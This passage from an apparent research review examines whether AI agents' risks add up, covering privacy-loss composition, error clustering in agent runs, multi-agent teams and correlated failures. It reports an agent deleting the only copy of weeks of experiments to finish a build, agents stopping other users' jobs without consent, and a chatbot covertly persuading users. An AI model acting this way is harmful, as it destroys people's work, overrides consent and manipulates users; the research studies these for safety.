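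This assumption is a form of path-independence, and some sequences of actions violate it. An agent that backs up a database and then deletes the original has done little harm. If it deletes the original first, there is nothing left to back up. Both sequences contain the same two actions, so adding up exposure would give the same total for both.

Carbon accounting rests on the same kind of assumption. Φ would be the graph of warming against cumulative emissions, each tonne's charge would be the warming it adds, and other gases would be part of the outside conditions. Seshadri gave a physical reason for path-independence in the carbon case, and climate researchers have tested it by simulating the same total emissions on different schedules. Chen proves what follows from the assumption but does not show that it holds for AI agents, and warns that part of it fails by default when a contract defines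 its boundaries naively.

Warming is nearly proportional to emissions, so each tonne adds about the same amount, and a flat charge per tonne would be a good approximation. Nobody knows whether the risk from an agent's actions accumulates proportionally too, and the scale of the risk varies greatly between tasks. In Chen's companion paper, the reserve needed to release half of an agent's authority was 22 times as large for database changes (6,457 units) as for customer refunds (289).

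Chen also proves a guarantee about the budget. A gate approves an action only if a cautious estimate of its toll fits within the remaining budget, and then deducts that estimate. As long as the estimates are high enough, the true tolls of the approved actions cannot add up to more than the starting budget. This limits the risk added compared with the safe defaults, which may do harm themselves. For instance, if an agent saves an urgent safety warning as a draft instead of sending it, the delay could be worse than an error in the email. Chen therefore describes the result as a guarantee about accounting and does not claim that tolls improve outcomes.

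### Privacy loss

Differential privacy is a way of publishing statistics while limiting what they reveal about any one person. Its privacy budget provably adds up, without assumptions about how people or agents behave. A computer adds random noise to the answer to each query, so that including or leaving out one person's record changes the probability of any answer by a factor of at most e^ε, where ε (epsilon) is the privacy loss. For ε = 0.1 the factor is 1.105, so an answer that had a 10 percent chance without the record has at most about an 11 percent chance with it. Developers can train machine-learning models in a similar way, and each training step that uses the data uses up some of the budget.

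Given the earlier answers, one person's record changes the probability of each new answer by a factor of at most e^0.1, which is a privacy loss of 0.1. The probability of a sequence of answers is the product of these conditional probabilities, so for 100 queries it changes by a factor of at most (e^0.1)^100 = e^10. The privacy losses therefore add up to at most 10. *Composition Theorems for Multiple Differential Privacy Constraints* (2026) credits Dwork and colleagues with this simple sum.

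A loss of 10 is poor protection, since it allows a factor of about 22,000. Advanced composition gives a smaller total in exchange for a small additional probability, δ (delta), roughly the chance that the smaller limit fails. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) gives the formula for k queries:

total ε = ε × √(2k ln(1/δ)) + kε(e^ε − 1).

With k = 100, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.00001, the two terms are 4.80 and 1.05, so the total is about 5.9. The factor falls from 22,000 to about 350. The total is lower because 0.1 is the most any answer can reveal, and many reveal less. The noise also makes some answers misleading, so the losses partly cancel. The first term grows with the square root of the number of queries, much as the typical distance covered in a random walk grows with the square root of the number of steps.

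The simple sum is better for few queries. At these values of ε and δ, advanced composition gives a lower total only from the 29th query onward. Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath derive a tighter bound in *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy* (2013). Their bound is never higher than the simple sum and is about 5.3 for the 100 queries.

*Preserving Statistical Validity* warns that a δ of around 1 divided by the number of people in the database is meaningless, because it would permit publishing a few people's complete records. For a database of 100,000 people, a δ of 0.00001 would therefore be far too large.

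These sums work because privacy loss is defined as a worst case. The limit on each query must hold for every possible database, record and answer. *Advances in Differential Privacy and Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2024) formally defines repeated queries with an adversary who chooses each new query after seeing the previous answers. ε still covers the conditional risk because it already allows for every possible history.

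The designers of a privacy system can guarantee ε because they choose how much noise to add, but an operator cannot choose the chance that an agent's email will cause a lawsuit. Some actions do have a comparable worst case. If software limits each refund to $50, 100 refunds cannot pay out more than $5,000, whatever the agent's reasons. Most actions have no such limit on their consequences. Even the privacy budget limits only what the answers reveal, not the harm someone could do with the information.

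### Interactions between components

*CENTRY* acknowledges that its three components can interact. It treats the sum of their risks as an approximation and includes the interactions in the component figures.

Suppose a flaw in the data causes 2 points of expected harm with a weak model and 6 with a more capable one. If an assessor assigns the extra 4 points to the dataset, its risk triples when the operator upgrades the model, even though the data have not changed. If the assessor assigns them to the model, it looks more dangerous than it would be with clean data. Either way, the total is right for this combination of model and data, but the component figures don't predict the risk of other combinations.

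*CENTRY* also gives conditions under which total risk divides exactly into contributions. Doubling every component's rating must double the total, and the total must change smoothly with the ratings. If the ratings of two components are 3 and 4 and the total is √(3² + 4²) = 5, the contributions are 1.8 and 3.2. They add up to 5, but removing the second component would leave a risk of 3, not 1.8. Contributions that add up exactly can therefore still be a poor guide to the effect of a change. The conditions also exclude simple kinds of synergy, such as a total equal to the product of two ratings, because doubling both ratings would quadruple the total.

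The framework's guarantee for the whole system allows for a limited error from interactions. If the three budgets total 10 points and interactions can add at most 4, the framework guarantees that total risk will probably stay below 14. *CENTRY* notes that complex systems may need a separate estimate of this error.

### Rare, very large losses

Suppose an agent issues 1,000 refunds a day, each with a 1 percent chance of a $50 error. The expected loss is $500 a day. The agent also carries out one daily action with a 1-in-100,000 chance of losing $100 million, which adds $1,000 and brings the expected daily loss to $1,500. That total is correct, but two-thirds of it comes from an event that happens about once in 274 years and that the operator will probably never see. On nearly every day, the loss is around $500.

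An error in that one probability can outweigh everything else in the budget. If the true chance is 1 in 10,000, the expected loss is $10,500 a day. An operator would need about 300,000 independent trials without a failure to be 95 percent confident that the chance is below 1 in 100,000. Measuring the refunds carefully would not reduce this uncertainty.

In some cases the expected loss depends mainly on the largest loss that anyone thinks to include. Suppose there is a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing $1,000, a 1-in-10,000 chance of losing $10,000, and so on, with each tenfold larger loss ten times less likely. Each size of loss then adds $1 to the expected loss, so the total is $4 if the list stops at $1 million and $10 if it stops at $1 trillion.

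*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) splits expected harm into three factors: the probability of a harmful action, its severity, and how far its effects reach. Multiplying the averages of these factors gives the right answer only if they vary independently, but a single attack can raise all three. Suppose an attack occurs 3 percent of the time and makes harmful actions ten times as likely and ten times as severe. Those two factors each average 1.27 times their normal level, and multiplying the averages gives 1.6 times the normal harm. The true average is 0.97 × 1 + 0.03 × 100, or about 4 times the normal harm.

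In their simulation, the true expected loss was 2.1 times the product of the averages, and one episode in a thousand had a loss more than 210 times the expected loss. Attacks occurred in 3 percent of episodes but accounted for 98 percent of the worst 1 percent. The researchers, who work at the US Federal Reserve, chose the inputs for illustration, so these figures demonstrate the mechanism but do not estimate its size in practice. They also argue that agents built on the same model share its faults, so using more of them does not dilute a failure that affects them all. Such a failure resembles the last row of the union-bound table, where failure is very unlikely but enormous.

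A bank can hold capital in reserve to cover losses. Nagaraj and Lee argue that no reserve can do this for irreversible harm, such as the release of stolen data, and that only preventing the action works. Their formal result assumes that human review cannot catch the irreversible action, so the conclusion follows almost automatically. Even without that assumption, a budget for expected losses treats a one-in-a-billion chance of losing $1 billion the same as a certain loss of $1. An operator who could not survive the larger loss also needs a limit on the worst outcome of any single action.

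Chen calculates capital separately from the tolls, and this capital is not additive because it depends only on the worst single action allowed. If the riskiest action an agent may take requires a reserve of 1,000 units, allowing another, irreversible action that requires 600 leaves the reserve at 1,000. The new action still has a positive toll, because the toll measures the risk the action adds compared with its safe default.

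### Harms without a common unit

A single total also requires a common unit. An AI agent at a bank can lose money, expose customers' data and break regulations, and Nagaraj and Lee argue that there is no defensible exchange rate between these harms. Suppose one action would lose $1,000 and another would expose 200 customer records. The second is worse only if exposing a record counts as more than $5 of harm.

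Toxicologists need weights too, but they can measure how much of each chemical produces the same effect. Lost money and exposed records share no such effect. Courts and insurers put prices on data breaches, so Nagaraj and Lee probably go too far in ruling out any defensible rate. But those prices depend partly on value judgements, and two reasonable operators could choose prices that rank the same actions differently.

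Nagaraj and Lee replace the single number with a set of acceptable safeguards, which contains every combination of measures (such as human review, restricted permissions and the ability to undo actions) that would keep all the harms within their limits. The set also reflects that safeguards are not interchangeable, since more review time cannot make a published file private again. A simpler solution is to cap each kind of harm separately, as radiation regulators do for the skin and the lens of the eye. Separate caps need no exchange rate between harms, but the operator cannot use spare room under one cap to justify exceeding another.

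## Experiments on whether an AI agent's errors accumulate independently

A fatigue engineer can apply the same loads to identical specimens in different orders, but researchers can rarely repeat an AI agent's run with its steps rearranged, because the agent chooses each step in response to the previous one. They have instead compared success on short and long tasks, labelled the steps of recorded runs, and inserted errors into a model's history. Wrong steps clearly cluster, but it is less clear whether one wrong step causes the next or whether some tasks produce many.

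### A constant risk per minute

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent's hazard rate stays constant throughout a task. The hazard rate is the chance of failing in the next step or minute, given no failure so far. He used results from METR, a research organisation that had tested agents on 170 tasks in software engineering, cybersecurity, reasoning and machine learning. METR measures a task's length by how long a person needs to do it, not how long the agent takes.

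If an agent has a constant hazard rate of λ per minute, its chance of completing a task of t minutes is e^(−λt). The total hazard λt is additive, so two half-hour tasks have the same total hazard as one hour-long task. Under the LNT model, the chance that a dose of radiation causes no cancer has the same form, with dose in place of minutes. A constant hazard rate also gives each agent a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. An agent with a half-life of one hour would complete 25 percent of two-hour tasks and 6 percent of four-hour tasks. Ord suggested that long tasks consist of many parts, and that an agent fails the whole task if it fails any one part.

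On this hypothesis, an agent completes 80 percent of tasks that are 0.32 times as long as its half-life. The best agent in METR's data, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a half-life of 59 minutes, so it should have completed 80 percent of 19-minute tasks. METR's estimate was 15 minutes. Ord considered this close enough, given the noise in the data, and claimed only that the hazard rate was roughly constant.

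Gus Hamilton then fitted METR's data with a more flexible formula, the Weibull curve:

chance of success = e^(−(t/s)^k),

where s sets the timescale. The hazard rate is constant if k is 1, falls during the task if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. Hamilton found values below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord accepted the result and gave up his earlier hypothesis, because the departure from 1 was statistically significant for every single model.

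The change has little effect on tasks close to the half-life in length, but a large effect on much shorter or longer ones. For an agent with a half-life of one hour, setting k to 0.6 raises the success rate on four-hour tasks from 6 percent to 20 percent. But it shortens the longest task that the agent completes 99 percent of the time from 52 seconds to 3 seconds.

Even that 3-second figure depends on the choice of curve. METR's formula, the log-logistic curve, fits the data slightly better than the Weibull curve, and Ord notes that it makes the 99 percent length about 20 times as long. A gatekeeper that wants to keep the risk of failure at 1 percent has to work in this range, where the data are not enough to determine which curve is right.

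### How mixed tasks imitate a falling hazard

Ord had warned in a footnote to his original paper that the hazard could appear to fall when it does not. Suppose half of the tasks are easy, with a constant 1 percent chance of failure per minute, and half are hard, with a constant 10 percent chance. On ten-minute tasks, the agent completes 90 percent of the easy ones and 35 percent of the hard ones, or 63 percent overall. On thirty-minute tasks, it completes 74 percent of the easy ones and 4 percent of the hard ones, or 39 percent overall.

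The hazard rate calculated from the overall figures is 5.5 percent in the first minute, 3.5 percent after ten minutes and 1.5 percent after thirty. It falls because nearly all the hard tasks have failed by thirty minutes, so the remaining ones are nearly all easy. The agent does not become more reliable during any task.

Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that better measurements of the same kind would not solve this problem. If tasks vary in difficulty, a Weibull curve with k = 0.6 across tasks can come from any k of 0.6 or more within each task. Hamilton's result is therefore compatible with a hazard that falls, stays constant or rises as the agent works.

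Repeated runs of the same task can provide the missing information, by comparing the chance that an agent completes a one-hour task twice in a row with its chance of completing a two-hour task once. If the hazard rate is constant during each task, the two chances are equal, even when tasks vary in difficulty, as long as the mix of difficulties is the same at both lengths. If the hazard rises during a task, the agent is more likely to fail the two-hour task, because it includes a second hour that the shorter runs never reach. The comparison resembles the split-dose experiments on cells.

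A constant hazard also implies that requiring four successes out of four would cut the half-life to a quarter. Zhao reports that Merlet Echavarría found it falls by a factor of only 2.3 to 2.4 in METR's data, which corresponds to a k of about 1.6. Zhao's estimates also point to a rising hazard for all five frontier models in METR's first data release, but in the second release the result depends on how METR obtained the human completion times.

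This is only suggestive evidence of a rising hazard. The calculation treats a two-hour task as a one-hour task that keeps going, but METR never observed the same task at two lengths. The time a task takes a human may also be a poor measure of its difficulty for an agent, which could produce the same pattern even if the hazard did not change during the task. Zhao concludes that only experiments on the same task at several lengths can separate these explanations.

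### Wrong steps after wrong steps

*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studies individual steps instead of whole tasks. It uses 2,518 runs in which agents repaired software, operated a computer through a terminal or analysed biological data. In the software and terminal runs, human-checked labels mark every step as correct or wrong. A step is wrong if the agent should have avoided that decision given the evidence it had at the time, and if the decision leads away from any path that could still solve the task.

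In software engineering, the chance of a wrong step was 3.0 percent after a correct step and 40.4 percent after a wrong one. In computer use, the figures were 5.3 and 58.1 percent. The table shows what these rates imply for a 30-step run, assuming that each step depends only on the one before and that the first step is as likely to be wrong as one that follows a correct step.

| | Software engineering | Computer use |
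|---|---|---|
| Chance of a wrong step after a correct one | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Chance of a wrong step after a wrong one | 40.4% | 58.1% |
| Long-run average error rate | 4.8% | 11.2% |
| Error-free runs, if steps were independent | 23% | 3% |
| Error-free runs, with the measured dependence | 40% | 20% |
| Wrong steps per flawed run, if independent | 1.9 | 3.5 |
| Wrong steps per flawed run, with the measured dependence | 2.4 | 4.0 |

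The average of 4.8 percent comes from 3.0/(3.0 + 59.6), where 59.6 percent is the chance that a correct step follows a wrong one. If steps were independent, 0.952³⁰, or 23 percent, of software-engineering runs would contain no errors. With the measured dependence, 0.97³⁰, or 40 percent, would. The average number of errors per run is about 1.4 in both cases, but dependence concentrates them in fewer runs.

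An operator who added up the error rates would therefore predict the number of wrong steps fairly well but greatly overestimate how many runs contain an error. For 30 software-engineering steps, this sum, the union bound, is 144 percent, while the actual chance of at least one error is about 60 percent.

### Difficult tasks as an alternative explanation

The jump from 3 to 40 percent could come from differences in task difficulty, even if no error causes another. Suppose the task is hard in a tenth of runs, where 45 percent of steps go wrong, and easy in the rest, where 0.5 percent do. Suppose also that steps within each run are independent. In the pooled data, the chance of a wrong step would be 3.1 percent after a correct step and 41 percent after a wrong one, almost the same as the measured figures. A wrong step would not affect the next one, but there would be a 91 percent chance that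 it came from a hard run.

The same example shows how the jump after an error is consistent with the falling hazard that Hamilton found. The average chance of an error is about 5 percent at the first step but only 0.5 percent among runs with ten correct steps behind them, because almost no hard runs get that far. The chance is far higher in runs that have just gone wrong. Neither change requires an agent's reliability to vary during a run.

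*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) identifies task difficulty as the main confounder in this field. In several datasets, errors are more common after an earlier error, but the errors were not randomly assigned, so hard tasks may explain part of the pattern. The paper cites a study of systems that predict whether a run will fail, in which nearly all of the apparent accuracy came from comparing runs of different tasks. Early in a run, the systems could barely tell which attempts at the same task would fail.

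The cause matters less to a gatekeeper than to a scientist, because a wrong step is a warning either way. After one, the risk that the next step is also wrong is 40 percent, not 4.8 percent. The cause matters more in choosing a remedy. Restoring the agent to an earlier state should help if the first error led to the next, but if the task is too hard, the agent will probably go wrong again.

A gatekeeper can raise its risk estimate only if it notices the wrong step. Rahman and colleagues asked six leading models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, to find the first mistake in failed runs. The best success rate was 27 percent in software engineering and 32 percent in computer use. Newer models now exist, and a much smaller model that the researchers trained for the task did better than the large ones. Still, a conditional charge will often be too low if the gatekeeper relies on a general-purpose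 model to spot errors.

### Recovery and the cost of an error

In the runs that Rahman and colleagues studied, agents still solved the task 30.5 percent of the time after a first mistake. They never noticed the mistake in 38.5 percent of cases, and when they did, it was usually because of an error message. When nothing was visibly broken, they caught the mistake in only about one run in seven.

Recovery varied with the kind of work. Software-engineering agents overlooked 76 percent of their first mistakes but still solved 72 percent of the tasks, because failing tests exposed the errors. Computer-use agents usually noticed that something was wrong but solved only 19 percent. The researchers treat these contrasts as preliminary because the samples are small. If the contrasts hold up, a budget that counts every wrong step equally would give a mistake that a test catches within a minute the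 same weight as one that nobody catches.

Wang and colleagues illustrate the importance of recovery with a simple model. At each step, an agent on a correct course has a 3 percent chance of making an error, and an agent with an uncorrected error has a 5 percent chance of failing permanently. If agents never correct their errors, about 10 percent of runs avoid permanent failure for 100 steps. If agents have a 25 percent chance of correcting an outstanding error at each step, about 60 percent do. The number of steps and the chance of making an error while on course are the same in both cases, so predicting the outcome also requires knowing the rate of recovery.

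Rahman and colleagues found no decisive first error in about 43 percent of the failed runs. In these runs, the failure built up over several weak decisions. A running total might suit them better, although the researchers did not test whether the number of weak decisions predicts failure.

### Planting errors on purpose

An experiment can remove the confounder by keeping the task the same and changing only the earlier errors. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) did this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* with a task that requires no planning. They gave a language model a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a number between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total.

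The researchers then replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, a chosen share of which were wrong, and measured its accuracy at turn 100. They counted an answer as correct if the model added the right number to the previous total, even if that total was wrong.

Accuracy at turn 100 fell as the share of planted errors rose. The researchers call this self-conditioning. They attribute it to language models learning to produce the most likely continuation of a text, since after many wrong answers another wrong answer is a likely continuation. A long history also reduced accuracy when every earlier answer was correct. In very large models, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, this effect largely disappeared but self-conditioning remained. Self-conditioning is good evidence of a true sequence effect, since the task and its length were the same and only the earlier mistakes differed.

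The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models that reason before they answer. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have trained them to produce correct results rather than likely continuations. They also don't have access to their reasoning from earlier turns, and the researchers found no sign that they used their previous answers. Hiding the history from other models also reduced the effect, but asking them to check their own work did not fully remove it.

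Most current agents reason before they act, so they are probably less prone to this imitation than the models that showed it in 2025. But the evidence that reasoning removes the effect comes from one family of models and a very simple task. Sinha and colleagues also found self-conditioning in more realistic agent tests, such as online shopping and web research.

Real errors can also cause later ones without any imitation. An agent that edits the wrong file changes the conditions for its next step, and a false assumption in its plan can distort every later decision. The word-list task excluded such effects by design. The runs that Rahman and colleagues collected were largely from recent models, and the wrong steps in those runs were still clustered. The effects of earlier errors, difficult tasks or both could explain the clustering.

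Wang and colleagues also cite a study by Lee that helps to separate these causes by comparing repeated runs of the same model on the same task. After one tool call departed from the usual sequence, the chance that the next would also depart rose by 22.7 percentage points. The increases in Rahman and colleagues' data are larger, at 37 points for software engineering and 53 for computer use. The studies define errors differently, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that errors lead to further errors and that difficult tasks account for part of the increase.

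### Chains of twenty parts

In *APIFlow-Bench*, Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026) tested whether an agent's errors on larger parts of a task are independent. Their benchmark simulates online services that an agent operates by sending requests. In one part, for example, the agent must renew an expired login, fetch a sensor reading and report the value. The researchers tested 19 models on single parts and on chains of up to 20 parts in the same simulated world.

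They then multiplied each model's pass rates on the separate parts to predict how often it would pass the whole chain. For chains of two parts, the predicted pass rate of 84 percent was almost exactly right. For chains of 20 parts, the predicted rate was 41.4 percent, but the actual rate was 74.4 percent. That is the rate that would result if each part failed independently 1.5 percent of the time, instead of the 4.3 percent implied by the prediction.

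Lenient grading explains some of this gap. On a chain, an agent must get the final part right, along with any earlier results the chain depends on, but it doesn't have to pass every check it would face if given the parts separately. Successful runs on 20-part chains used a median of 14 requests, fewer than one per part. The researchers cannot say how much of the gap is due to this leniency and how much is because models that do well on one part of a world also do well on the others.

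They also left out two of the eleven worlds with full-length chains, because no model passed the 20-part chain in either. Including these worlds lowers the pass rate to 60.9 percent. Each chain has a reference solution, but the instructions omit some steps that the grader checks, so these failures may reflect unclear instructions more than limited ability. Still, excluding chains because every model failed them tends to make the rest look easier.

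Even in the remaining nine worlds, most failures came from two. The models passed 4 percent of runs in one of them, 18 percent in the second, and about 92 percent across the other seven, close to their 93 percent on single parts. In most failing runs, the models did the work correctly but then gave a wrong or incomplete final answer. The number of parts was therefore a poor predictor of failure, which depended mostly on the world.

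No accepted formula has replaced the assumption that an agent's errors are independent. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, lists as an open question whether any general theory can predict how reliably agents complete such tasks.

### Failed tasks and harmful ones

All of these experiments measure mistakes or failed tasks, but a harm budget is meant to limit harm, and an agent can fail without hurting anyone. Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems and found none in which an agent changed a shared or outside system. The agents were answering questions and writing programs in closed test environments, so their failures wasted little more than time and computing.

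An agent can also do serious damage while completing its task. In one run described by Rahman and colleagues, the disk ran out of space while an agent was building a software project. The agent deleted the largest directory it could find and completed the project, and the benchmark scored the task as solved. The directory had held the only copy of a long-running experiment, so the deletion destroyed weeks of computation.

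The researchers audited all 2,518 runs for unsafe actions and counted 65. None was necessary for the task, and 75 percent were irreversible. The runs contain roughly 78,000 steps, so about one step in 1,600 was both unsafe and irreversible. The count is uncertain because the two AI models that judged the actions often disagreed, but it is far smaller than the 6,967 mistakes the researchers classified.

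Counting every mistake equally would hide these few actions. Suppose an ordinary wrong command wastes one minute and the lost experiment had taken three weeks. The deletion does as much harm as 30,240 wrong commands. A budget of 100 mistakes would stop an agent after 100 wrong commands, which waste less than two hours, but would not stop it after a single deletion that destroyed three weeks of work.

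The deletion might not count as a mistake. Rahman and colleagues define a wrong step as one that leads away from any path that could solve the task, and this one freed the space that the agent needed to finish. Many of the other unsafe actions also came late in long runs, when agents were short of space or other resources and cleared files to keep going. The risk of such a step depends on how full the disk is and whether a copy exists elsewhere, so it cannot be inferred from the number of earlier steps or errors.

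## Experiments on groups of AI agents and on repeated influence over people

An operator who runs nine agents could give each one a risk score and add up the scores. The total is meaningful only if the agents' risks are independent, an assumption toxicologists test with chemical mixtures. Errors already cluster within a single agent's run. In a group, agents can also leave a problem for one another to handle, compete for the same resource or share a fault.

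### Teams that check less than one agent

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same programming jobs to a single agent and to a team of nine agents running on the same model. The team's manager divided each job among eight coders, who could not message one another. The researchers ran each arrangement about 30 times with each of five Anthropic models.

In the first job, the agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and every missed case was fatal. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient, but it could not do both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27 to meet the first target. That would bring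 the average cost to at least $1,445, while an average of $1,000 would pay for only 14 treatments. The agents therefore had to choose between safety and cost. Their safety score was the share of sepsis cases that the program caught.

In the second job, the agents wrote a program to recommend 50 of 90 news articles. Half the articles were misinformation, which tended to attract more views. The safety score was the share of recommended articles that were not misinformation.

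| Model | Team's safety score minus single agent's, sepsis | Same difference, news |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | −59 points | −3 points |
| Opus 4.7 | −36 | −17 |
| Opus 4.6 | −35 | −12 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | −1 | −14 |
| Opus 4.1 | −5 | −15 |

Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, had the largest gap on one job and the smallest on the other. Its sepsis teams caught about 17 fewer of the 28 cases than a single agent did. An operator could not have predicted this from the model's score when working alone. A fixed correction for teamwork would not help either, because the order of the models by size of gap changes between the two jobs.

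The researchers attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group does less about a problem because someone else might deal with it. They had a language model read the transcripts and record whether any agent tested the finished program, noticed harmful results and tried to fix them. If a single agent tests its program half the time, at least one of nine such agents acting independently would test it 99.8 percent of the time. Yet Mythos Preview's sepsis teams tested less often than a single agent did, and they were also less likely to fix the harm when they noticed it.

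The gap on the sepsis job averaged 24 points across all five models. It shrank to 4 points when the researchers compared runs with the same record of testing, noticing and fixing, so these behaviours account for 84 percent of it. On the news job they account for only 16 percent, which is not statistically significant. Neither figure is a causal estimate, because the researchers did not assign the behaviours at random. The model that labelled the transcripts also had access to each run's final score, which could have influenced its labels, although it had to support each label with a quotation.

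The evidence on the remedies is stronger because the researchers did assign those. They could appoint one of the eight coders as safety lead, with authority to change any file, or have the manager write safety requirements for the whole team.

| Arrangement | Gain over the plain team, sepsis | Gain over the plain team, news |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 points | 12.4 points |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 | 4.3 |
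| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 |
| Team with a safety document | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Team with both lead and document | 31.8 | 8.5 |

Combining the lead with the document was the most reliable remedy, but on the news job it closed only about two-thirds of the gap, and the lead alone did almost nothing. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help on either job, even when reviewers were instructed to look for safety problems. On the sepsis job, making every coder personally responsible for safety did not close the gap either.

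Appointing a safety lead raised the sepsis score by 26 points without adding an agent or changing the model. A risk total based only on the number and type of agents would be the same with or without a lead. The total would also have to account for how the team divides responsibility, and the news results suggest that the effect of this division depends on the job.

Srinivasan and colleagues also had teams of agents write consulting proposals, some for ethically dubious clients. Teams running on Opus 4.1 wrote clearly less ethical proposals than a single agent did, but the gap was smaller for most of the newer models. All of the models came from one company, so the effects may differ in size for other companies' models.

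### Separate agents with a shared resource

The agents in those teams had a common goal. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) studied teams in which each agent served a different user but all drew on the same resource, and compared them with a coordinator, a single agent that served all the users.

The experiments used four settings: researchers' agents sharing a computing budget, programmers' agents sharing the machines that test code before a release, patients' agents seeking urgent appointments at a fully booked clinic, and personal assistants arranging a joint meal order or booking. The table gives results for three of these settings, for teams whose agents could message one another.

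| Setting and measure | Opus 5: coordinator | Opus 5: team | Sonnet 5: coordinator | Sonnet 5: team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget, share of best possible value | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Code release, share of best possible value | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic, urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

In the personal assistant setting, one user made a request, such as to pay more so that others could pay less. The coordinator fulfilled it about twice as often as the teams did.

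In the computing setting, a shortage arises when the users' combined demand exceeds the budget. In one scenario, four users had jobs that needed 288 million tokens in total, but the budget was 100 million. The average user needed 72 million, which the budget would have covered if nobody else had been using it, so testing each agent alone would reveal no shortage. But the shortage does not explain the gap in the table, because the coordinator faced the same shortage and the scores are relative to the best plan that the budget allowed.

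Much of the gap came from how the agents responded to one another. As computing teams grew from four to sixteen agents, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that took any action fell from 66 to 10 percent. This resembles the diffusion of responsibility in the sepsis teams, though the computing agents had no shared goal. In groups of four and eight, adding a lead that directed the others and ranked jobs by value raised the score above the coordinator's.

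Timing caused many failures among the personal assistants. In at least 94 percent of the completed runs, the agent that placed the order was sent the message with the user's request, but it had that message in view when ordering in only 47 to 67 percent. The researchers reran failed runs with a check that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages. With Opus 5, 73 percent of these reruns honoured the request, compared with 46 percent of reruns without the check. The outcome can therefore depend on whether the same messages arrive before or after the order, which is a sequence effect between agents.

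A count of bad actions could also mislead an operator. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' computing jobs without consent about four to seven times per run. Runs with such interference usually produced more total value than other runs of the same scenario, perhaps because some of the stopped jobs were less important. A cap on interference would protect individual users but might reduce the total value the group produces.

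Paliskara and colleagues mostly measured lost value rather than harm, although a missed urgent appointment comes close to harm. Their results also do not show that groups always do worse. In the clinic, Opus 5 teams did better when the agents could not message one another directly. Instructions to book urgent patients the same day, act on information from relatives and finish each booking before ending the call raised success from 71 to 95 percent, compared with 84 percent for the coordinator.

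### Copies that fail together

Agents can also fail together without interacting at all, because copies of one model share its weaknesses.

Suppose a company runs 100 copies of an agent, each with an average 1 percent chance per day of making a $1,000 error. In one case the errors are independent. In the other, a misleading input reaches every copy on one day in a hundred and raises each copy's chance of an error to 50 percent. On other days the chance is about 0.5 percent.

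| | Independent errors | Shared weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss per day | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Days with at least one error | 63% | 40% |
| Days with 20 or more errors | Practically none | 1% |

The expected loss is the same in both cases. The company with the shared weakness has fewer bad days and might look safer for months, but it loses about $50,000 on any day the misleading input arrives.

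Using different models reduces shared errors less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Agreement was substantially higher for models from the same developer or with the same architecture, and for more accurate models. A company that replaces half its agents with an equally capable model from another developer may therefore still have many of the same weaknesses.

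This measure is of limited use in a harm budget. It covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it does not by itself give the chance that they fail on the same day. Models could also agree without a common origin, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. The researchers found similar results with other measures of agreement, but those results came from tests with set questions, not from agents at work.

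*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) isolates the effect of agents making the same choice. Each agent's instructions contained a number, and the nine agents in a group received either the same number or nine different ones. Both versions of the experiment used the same 24 numbers nine times each, so they differed only in how the instructions were grouped.

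| | Same number within a group | Different numbers within a group |
|---|---|---|
| Sol: agents choosing resource A, out of 216 | 160 | 158 |
| Sol: average jobs completed per group | 5.12 | 7.25 |
| Sol: groups that completed all eight jobs, out of 24 | 0 | 9 |
| Gemini: agents choosing resource A, out of 216 | 142 | 144 |
| Gemini: average jobs completed per group | 5.50 | 7.25 |
| Gemini: groups that completed all eight jobs, out of 24 | 1 | 13 |

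Groups completed about two more jobs when their members had different numbers, although the agents' individual choices were almost the same in total. Agents with the same number presumably tended to crowd one resource and leave another idle. A third model, Haiku, chose resource A in every condition, so different numbers could not improve its results.

In the example of the 100 copies, failing together didn't change the average loss, because each error cost $1,000 regardless of the others. Here it also changed the average, because the value of one agent's choice depended on the others' choices. An operator who adds up expected losses therefore needs to know whether the cost of an error depends on how many others occur.

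### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

AI systems can also influence the same person many times. If each persuasive message moved opinion by a fixed amount, a cap on messages would limit the total influence. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) describes a field experiment on repeated influence that randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups.

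One group spent eight weeks using a chatbot that secretly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. A second group used an ordinary chatbot, and a third did the same but then had a single conversation in which the AI openly tried to persuade them. The covert arguments moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question. The open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

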